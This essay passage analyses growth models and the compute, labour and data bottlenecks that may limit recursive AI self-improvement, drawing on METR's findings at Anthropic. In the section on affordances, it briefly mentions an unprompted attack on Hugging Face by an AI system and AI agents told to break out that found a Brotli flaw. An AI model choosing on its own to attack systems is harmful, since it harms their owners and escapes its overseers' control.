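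A city runs short of something before it reaches infinite size, and growth then stalls or reverses unless an innovation resets the process. Bettencourt and colleagues treat a reset as a fresh start of the equation, with new constants, from the size the city has reached. Since $t_c$ falls as the starting size rises, each cycle is shorter than the last unless the innovation also lowers $a$. If each cycle starts at ten times the starting size of the previous one, with the same $a$, it lasts 71 per cent as long. A first cycle of 100 years is then followed by cycles of 71, 50 and 35 years, and the city would need infinitely many innovations within about 342 years.

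The weak step is using $\beta$ in the growth equation for a single city, because Bettencourt and colleagues measured it by comparing large and small cities. If a small town doubled its population, its wages wouldn't necessarily rise to those of a town already twice its size.

For AI, $N$ might be the total amount of research labour, human and artificial. The equation then reaches infinity only if doubling that labour more than doubles the rate at which it adds to itself. Deciding what counts as a reset is harder. If the resets are the transformer in 2017, GPT-3 in 2020 and the turn to reasoning models in 2024, the gaps are getting longer, whereas the theory requires them to get shorter. Adding mixture-of-experts models and low-precision training to the list would shorten the gaps. A fair test would fix the criterion beforehand. For example, it could count a reset when new models stop fitting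 the existing scaling curve and fit one with different constants instead.

### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's name for the set of new things that can be made in one step from what already exists is the *adjacent possible*. A person with a wheel and a box can make a wheelbarrow, but not yet a bicycle. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) gives his equation as

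$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \sum_{k=1}^{M_t} \alpha^k \binom{M_t}{k}$$

where $M_t$ is the number of items at step $t$, the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose $k$ of them, and $\alpha^k$ is the share of those combinations that produces something new. The share falls as $k$ rises because larger combinations are presumably harder to find and test, as *Biocosmology* (2022) explains.

Take 10 items and $\alpha = 0.1$. Changes to single items yield $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ new item. The 45 pairs yield 0.45, the 120 triples yield 0.12 and everything larger yields about 0.02, which makes 1.59 in all. The sum always equals $1.1^{M_t} - 1$, so the later steps are easy to compute:

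| Step | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 36 |
| 7 | 67 |
| 8 | 666 |
| 9 | about $4 \times 10^{27}$ |

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) point out in *The TAP equation* that growth is much faster than exponential because both the numbers of combinations and the number of terms in the sum grow. In continuous time, this example reaches infinity after 5.1 steps. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives a similar date for a related version and notes that the ageing of old items can sometimes prevent growth from becoming infinite.

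Small changes to the equation can considerably delay the explosion or prevent it. Cortês and colleagues try starting the sum at pairs, and with the same numbers that version takes eight steps to reach 20 items and passes 20,000 only at step 13. They also let a fraction of the items disappear at each step. In the first version, 10 items still take off eventually if 15 per cent disappear each time, but they die out if 20 per cent do. These cases are hard to tell apart from the first few steps.

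*Is There a 4th Law* claims that the equation roughly fits the history of molecules, living species and human tools. But a long quiet period followed by a sharp rise is a common shape, and anyone fitting the equation can adjust $\alpha$, the starting number and the length of a step.

The equation also ignores the work of finding which combinations succeed. At the eighth step in the example, a typical new item combines about six old ones. There are roughly 100 million ways to choose six items from 67, and only about 100 of them work. If a laboratory can test a thousand pairs per step and one in a hundred works, it gains ten items per step however many it already has, so its total grows linearly. AI research is closer to this case, because testing a combination of training methods uses compute. The methods also overlap, so combining them saves less than their separate gains suggest, as Gundlach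 and colleagues found.

### A version for language models

*A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (Marín, 2025) adds resource limits to Kauffman's equation and uses the result to explain why abilities appear suddenly. A system is *ergodic* if, given enough time, it passes through all its possible states. Marín argues that language models are not ergodic because the words they have already written restrict what they can write next. This is true of models of any size, so it can't explain why larger models gain abilities.

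Marín's final equation is

$$A_{t+1} = A_t + \sum_{l} g_l \sum_{i=1}^{|V|} \alpha(i,t)\binom{|V|}{i}$$

where $A_t$ is the set of states the model can reach, $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary, and $g_l$ turns combinations of tokens into larger units such as phrases. The weight $\alpha(i,t)$ multiplies limits from the model's design, its training data and its context, on the reasoning that a model fails if any essential part fails.

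The sum now runs over a fixed vocabulary. In Kauffman's equation, new items become ingredients for the next step, and that feedback causes the explosion. Without that feedback, and with constant weights, the ten items above would increase by 1.59 at every step and number about 23 after eight steps instead of 666. Marín's equation could still produce a jump if the weights jumped, but then we would have to explain why they did.

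The experiments don't fix this problem. Marín tested GPT-2 XL, OPT and Pythia, which all had 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the results can't show how small models differ from large ones. The models answered school mathematics questions that Marín had sorted into easy, medium and hard by their order in the dataset. GPT-2 XL's best score was 20 per cent and OPT's was 8.9 per cent. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. On 90 questions, it would score as low as OPT less than once in a thousand tries, so the scoring probably failed to recognise many of OPT's answers. Marín interprets the rise and fall of these scores as evidence of phase transitions.

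To test how constraints interact, Marín defines "performance" as a weighted sum of the three constraint measures plus a term for their interaction. Marín then finds that the constraints account for 95 to 99.8 per cent of the variation in performance, which is expected because performance is calculated from them. Two of the measures also correlate perfectly in all three models, but each correlation appears to rest on three data points, judging by the significance figures Marín reports.

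A third experiment shuffled the answer options and found that the models' solutions changed in length and consistency. The models chose their words partly at random, so repeating a question without shuffling would also change the solutions. The effect of order is only the change beyond that random variation. A proper test of the theory would use one family of models at many sizes, with scores above chance and a measure of ability that doesn't include the constraints.

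### A threshold written into the model

While Kauffman's equation makes growth explode, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, suggest that AI systems could become too complex to keep improving. They built an agent-based model, a simulation of many separate units that follow rules. Each unit is a benchmark with a score $P_i$ between 0 and 1, and the average score $C$ stands for the system's complexity. Below a critical value, $C_{max}$, each score rises by a small random amount that is positive on average. Above it, the rule becomes

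$$P_i(t+1) = P_i(t) + \sigma z\, e^{\,1 + (C - C_{max})/C_{max}}$$

where $z$ is a random number with an average of zero and $\sigma$ sets the size of the swings. The average gain is now zero, and the swings grow as $C$ rises. In 200 runs with 2 to 20 benchmarks, Susnjak and colleagues set $C_{max}$ at 0.8. They call this value arbitrary and "not empirically derived".

The model therefore assumes erratic performance above the threshold, so finding it in the output is no evidence that real systems behave this way. The benchmarks affect one another only through the average that triggers the switch, and that average depends on which tests are chosen. A system that scores 0.85 on each of ten benchmarks is past the threshold, but adding an eleventh on which it scores zero lowers the average to 0.77, and the same system counts as stable again.

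The more useful contribution is a method for detecting when scores begin to vary more, which Susnjak and colleagues (2026) compare with established techniques on simulated data in the journal version. The method might help an evaluator notice real instability, if there were any. They also point to the "jagged" abilities of language models, which do well on some tasks and badly on others that seem no harder. But those abilities vary across tasks, whereas their simulated scores swing over time.

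In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) found a best level of complexity for training data. They trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a simple rule. Models trained on rules of intermediate complexity later did best on other tasks. Those trained on rules with uniform or repetitive output did worse, and those trained on highly chaotic rules often did too. Because the experiment varied the complexity of the training data, it can't show that a model becomes unstable when it grows too complex.

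### Uses that nobody can list

Kauffman has also argued that the adjacent possible has contents nobody can write down in advance, which sits awkwardly with an equation that counts them. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, turn this into an argument against artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the whole range of human abilities. It depends on *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to someone with a goal, and it runs roughly as follows:

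1. An object has an indefinite number of uses, and nobody can deduce one from another. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers or crack a coconut, and knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't tell anyone about the coconut.
2. An algorithm reasons only with the categories its designers gave it, openly or implicitly. It can recombine them but can't find a property that lies outside them.
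3. To notice that a property matters, a system must want something. Organisms do, because their parts maintain one another and the whole can die (the closure of constraints described earlier). Algorithms don't.
4. So no algorithm can find and exploit truly new uses, and general intelligence needs to.

Roli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. Random movements might reveal that the block is hard and sharp, but the robot has no way to determine that these properties matter and "moves to the left" doesn't. Opening the coconut may take several discoveries in a row, and the early ones produce no visible progress for a learning rule to reward. Roli and colleagues still expect powerful AI with fairly general abilities, and they leave open the possibility that machines built from living cells could go further.

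The second step is the weakest. A language model's designers fix its tokens and its arithmetic, but training produces the features inside it, which no designer lists. Human eyes also have a fixed set of receptors, and this doesn't limit people to a fixed set of ideas. Roli and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the data and the training goal still determine a network's categories implicitly. If "implicitly" covers everything a trained network does, no discovery by an AI system could count against the argument.

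Like any security flaw, the one that OpenAI's agents found in Brotli gave the program a use that its developers never listed. Roli and colleagues could reply that people had told the agents to break out and that "software flaw" was already a category. But the same objection applies to most human inventions, because their inventors also had a problem to solve and some idea of what a solution would look like.

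The robot example is about how long a search takes. Searching without signs of progress is slow but not impossible, and a system trained on human text doesn't begin with random movements, because its training text includes information about coconuts and sharp corners.

*Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that an AI system's actions never arise from the history of its internal organisation. It argues that a language model's weights and context are exactly such a history, and that the phrase is an obscure way of saying "memory". This refutes the claim as worded but not the third step, since a memory can exist without a self-maintaining body that has something to lose.

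Researchers have begun to test the disputed ability. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reach goals by working out unusual uses for the tools at hand. Even a perfect score wouldn't satisfy Roli and colleagues, because the people who wrote the test knew the answers. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) discusses agents that write new tools for themselves, which in theory lets them change what they can do. The paper expresses doubt that this happens in practice, since a model of human language produces the tools, and acknowledges that a test for this kind of creativity may be impossible.

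Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a related argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They maintain that no model we can build captures a complex system such as a human being acting in an open-ended environment. They reject the reply that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, and they attribute rising benchmark scores to contaminated training data, faulty tests and deliberate optimisation. Rapaport (2023) had answered their earlier book on the subject in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He argues that they show at most that the task is impractical with present mathematics, not that no other theory could succeed. A machine may also be able to do what people do without copying a human mind, just as an aircraft flies without a bird's anatomy.

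In a 2026 interview on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*), Jaeger restated the difference between organisms and AI in terms of judgement. He distinguished the ability to judge which problems are relevant from the ability to solve them. This version is easier to compare with what AI systems do. People still set the overall goals of today's systems, as Jaeger's view would suggest, but the systems often choose the intermediate goals. The unprompted attack on Hugging Face shows that a system can choose a harmful problem to solve even if it has no needs of its own.

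## How bottlenecks limit AI research that speeds itself up

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better models can do more of this work, which should bring the next model sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He wrote that a machine that surpassed every human intellectually could design even better machines, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

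Good treated machine design as purely intellectual work. AI research also needs chips to test ideas on, time for training runs to finish, data to learn from, and people to decide what is worth trying. A company can copy an agent in minutes but can't add a data centre that quickly. Experiments use most of the chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, leaving 10 per cent for final training runs.

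This loop is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for complete automation. People agree that some feedback exists but disagree about how strong it is.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If that part takes a share $p$ of the original time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

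$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent writing code and analysing results and 50 spent waiting for experiments to run. Agents that do the coding and analysis ten times as fast would cut the project to 55 days. Even infinitely fast agents would only cut it to 50, doubling the pace. If experiments took only 10 of the 100 days, the limit would be a factor of ten.

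The law assumes that the project's mix of tasks stays the same, but researchers would probably plan the project differently if coding took almost no effort, running smaller experiments and stopping them earlier. The share of tasks that only humans can do may also shrink as AI becomes more capable, as it does in the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If that share fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 100 times. By design, the model covers only the human bottleneck and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

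### One exponent

The production function used earlier for chips and engineers allows for more flexible research. Let $K$ now be the compute for experiments, $L$ the research labour (human or artificial) and $Y$ the pace of progress:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

With $\rho = -1$ and $K = 1$, this is Amdahl's law for a project that is half experiments. Now hold compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. For any negative $\rho$, the term $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to nothing, and the pace can't exceed

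$$Y_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{-1/\rho}$$

| Exponent $\rho$ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with twice the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | No limit |

An endless supply of brilliant researchers would therefore double the pace if the exponent is −1, or multiply it by 32 if it is −0.2. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and that range alone allows anything from a modest improvement to a hundredfold one. Past experience does little to narrow it, because a laboratory that doubled its staff would see almost the same gain whatever the exponent, as the column for twice the labour shows.

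The equal weights are also an assumption. With an exponent of −1, lowering the weight on compute to one tenth raises the limit from 2 to 10. The formula also treats today's mix of compute and labour as balanced. Extra researchers will help less than the table shows if compute is already scarcer, and more if labour is.

### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, in AI research itself. In their model, the quality of algorithms, $A$, improves at the rate

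$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi}\, F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

where $F$ is a production function like the one above and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ reflects how much past progress helps or hinders further progress, and $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. Once AI can replace researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so $L$ grows with $A$.

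If $\sigma$ is above 1, $F$ then also grows with $A$, and progress explodes when $\phi + \lambda > 1$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, fixed compute caps $F$, and an explosion requires $\phi > 1$. Whitfill and Wu find $\phi > 1$ implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. If compute and labour are good substitutes, a company should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages. The companies did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, $\sigma$, was 2.58. On this evidence, scarce compute would not stop an intelligence explosion.

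Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. Compute became cheaper, but models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive. Under this assumption, the estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. In theory, $\sigma$ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

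The two estimates disagree because they count different things as the scarce input, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company and year, so the lower estimate can't be based on observed changes in that number. The higher estimate is also fragile, because it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. With equal weights, 0.89 implies that the bottleneck would still limit research, but only at roughly 300 times the current pace.

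Ho and Whitfill have since argued for better evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, saying that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise.

### Whether compute would bind soon

Epoch AI took an exponent of −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that a software-driven acceleration would soon run short of compute. In reply, Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that studies of manufacturing typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several powers of ten. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that replacing every colleague of median ability with one as good as the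 best would speed up progress sixfold. Davidson also finds it hard to believe that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold.

He also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given capability, as well as twice as many agents. Both inputs to $F$ then double, so $F$ doubles whatever the elasticity is. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, the condition for an explosion becomes $\phi + \lambda > 1$ even when compute and labour are poor substitutes.

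The obvious reply is that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Better algorithms don't let a company run more of them, because it uses the same algorithms to make its largest model more capable. Davidson answers that progress in algorithms did not slow down over the previous ten years, even though the world could run fewer such experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. That is a good answer to the claim that labour is useless without more of these experiments, but a weaker one to the claim that the bottleneck is milder, because companies were also hiring quickly and the extra staff may have made up for the shortage.

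Gundlach's finding that many algorithmic gains depend on scale also counts against Davidson. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme formula for capability, $C = \min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ stops growing, better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that history may be a misleading guide, because researchers may have found methods that need huge training runs because compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they might find methods that need less. DeepSeek's engineers similarly adapted their methods when the export controls limited communication between their chips.

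Davidson's last argument, which he roughly ranks as the most important, is that researchers can improve AI by several routes, some of which may not need compute-heavy experiments. A shortage of compute would stop the acceleration only if it held back all of them. He thinks an exponent between −0.2 and 0 is most likely, and gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years' progress in under a year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years' progress in that time at about 20 per cent.

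The time each trip round the loop takes is a separate limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each trip takes two months, and the first doubles capability, the next triples it, the one after that quadruples it, and so on. Capability rises about 5,000-fold in the first year and eventually outgrows any exponential, but it is finite on every date. Training runs and tests that can't be shortened below some minimum time therefore rule out a true singularity, but growth can still be alarmingly fast.

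### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would speed up if hiring, chip purchases and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It requires

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

where $r$ is the return to research, $e$ is the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and $c$ is the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent.

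They set $r$ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For $c$ they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Treating capability as the exponential of the index gives $c \approx 6.5$. The loop therefore sustains itself if $e$ exceeds $1/6.5$, meaning that one more point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

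The actual figure seems to be lower than 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded, whereas 15 per cent per point would have required a gain of about nine times. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, and research output probably rises by less than the productivity of individual engineers.

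But the conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. In one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise $r$ to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. If research effort has grown faster than threefold, the threshold moves up again. METR calls the calibration "very loose", which seems right, and says that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming.

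Even an acceleration that does sustain itself for a while may stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one. The overall efficiency $A$ is given by

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

which is Amdahl's law again. Making one process free doubles overall efficiency, and then the growth spurt ends.

A contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives some evidence of this. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, entrants had cut the training time 33-fold in 82 steps, and a further 1 per cent cut took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly 2,500 dollars. METR let six AI models continue from a late entry with up to 10,000 dollars each. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some savings for little money, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. *An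 Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the easy ones. The contest is a harsh test because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

### The record so far

A model's *time horizon*, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on that update, puts growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute. While that share is small, developers can quickly expand reinforcement learning by taking chips from other work, but later they can expand it only as fast as their total chip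 supply grows.

METR's time horizon can no longer show whether progress is accelerating. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that higher values were unreliable with its current tasks.

The capabilities index has no such ceiling yet, and public models' scores on it have risen steadily. Epoch AI's figures are 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

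METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the index (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months.

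METR also listed reasons for caution, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and has no confidence in its conclusion about them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would help others go faster.

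Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A company in that position benefits from a reputation for rapid progress. But the finding was also inconvenient, because Anthropic had promised stronger security by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who think Anthropic's progress comes from spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR's statement about training compute addresses only part of this criticism, since experiments and research agents use compute too.

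Two facts partly explain the gap between the public trend and the internal one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the estimate for Anthropic was about 1.7 before METR added recent unreleased models. The public index also follows the best model from any company, so if Anthropic sped up by catching up with its rivals, the public trend would not change much.

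In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these guesses as very weak evidence. They don't contradict its own figure, though, because by Amdahl's law a twelvefold speed-up of 52 per cent of the work makes all of it 1.9 times as fast. The guesses were double those from a few months earlier, when staff were using Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, this doubling would meet Cunningham's 15 per cent threshold only if the two models were within about five index points of each other.

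Companies also publish figures on how much research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August. Help Net Security reported in September that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. These figures measure how much companies use AI, and even if AI does a large share of the work, research may speed up only slightly if the remaining work sets the pace.

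### Steady growth with changing inputs

Capability can follow the same smooth trend under very different bottlenecks. Suppose research effort has to triple each year to sustain the trend. If growth in chips and staff slows until it only doubles effort, and AI assistance multiplies effort by a further 1.5, the total still triples. AI's contribution is then large, but the trend is unchanged.

A company can also overcome a shortage every year by spending money. As with a series of S-curves, its smooth record doesn't show whether it can overcome the next shortage.

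*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a number modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number exceeds 1 when feedback from AI outweighs the growing difficulty of research. It can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1. A doubled growth rate at one company is therefore evidence of feedback, but doesn't show that the feedback would continue without new chips.

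### What forecasters expect

AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to get round most of these limits soon. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that METR's horizon doubles every four to four and a half months. Two of its members, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, ran the survey that Davidson cites. If the survey's sixfold figure is right, choosing experiments better can partly substitute for running more of them. thezvi calculates that METR's findings are several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and that a naive extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away.

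The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, at 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. To meet the panel's definition, AI has to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could speed up its own development for years without meeting that standard if the gains stayed in coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The panel's dates therefore conflict less directly with AI Futures than they seem to.

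An August 2025 survey by METR addressed the dispute more directly. Experts gave a 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. METR later found a doubling at Anthropic, which is a different measure but should probably raise both estimates.

Sceptics mostly accept that AI helps with research but doubt that the help compounds. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) thinks that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast take-off. The computer scientist Peter Bentley, quoted in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, says that a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* identifies data as the input most likely to limit self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that some researchers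 think most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data, while others think it consists largely of getting better data.

Several observations would help to separate these views:

| Observation | If bottlenecks bind | If AI gets round them |
|---|---|---|
| A company's compute stops growing | Algorithmic progress slows | It continues or speeds up |
| Agents get much larger research budgets | Gains level off after a few thousand dollars | Gains continue |
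| Companies finish new generations of models | The time between them stays at several months | It keeps shrinking |
| Researchers test work that is hard to check | It improves no faster than before | It speeds up too, perhaps after a delay |

The most useful experiment would measure the exponent directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling the researchers makes progress 1.33 times as fast at an exponent of −1 and 1.40 times as fast at −0.2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times the research labour and the same compute for experiments, progress would be about 2 times as fast at −1 and 6 times as fast at −0.2. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could give some teams a hundred times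 as much AI labour and compare their results with other teams' results.
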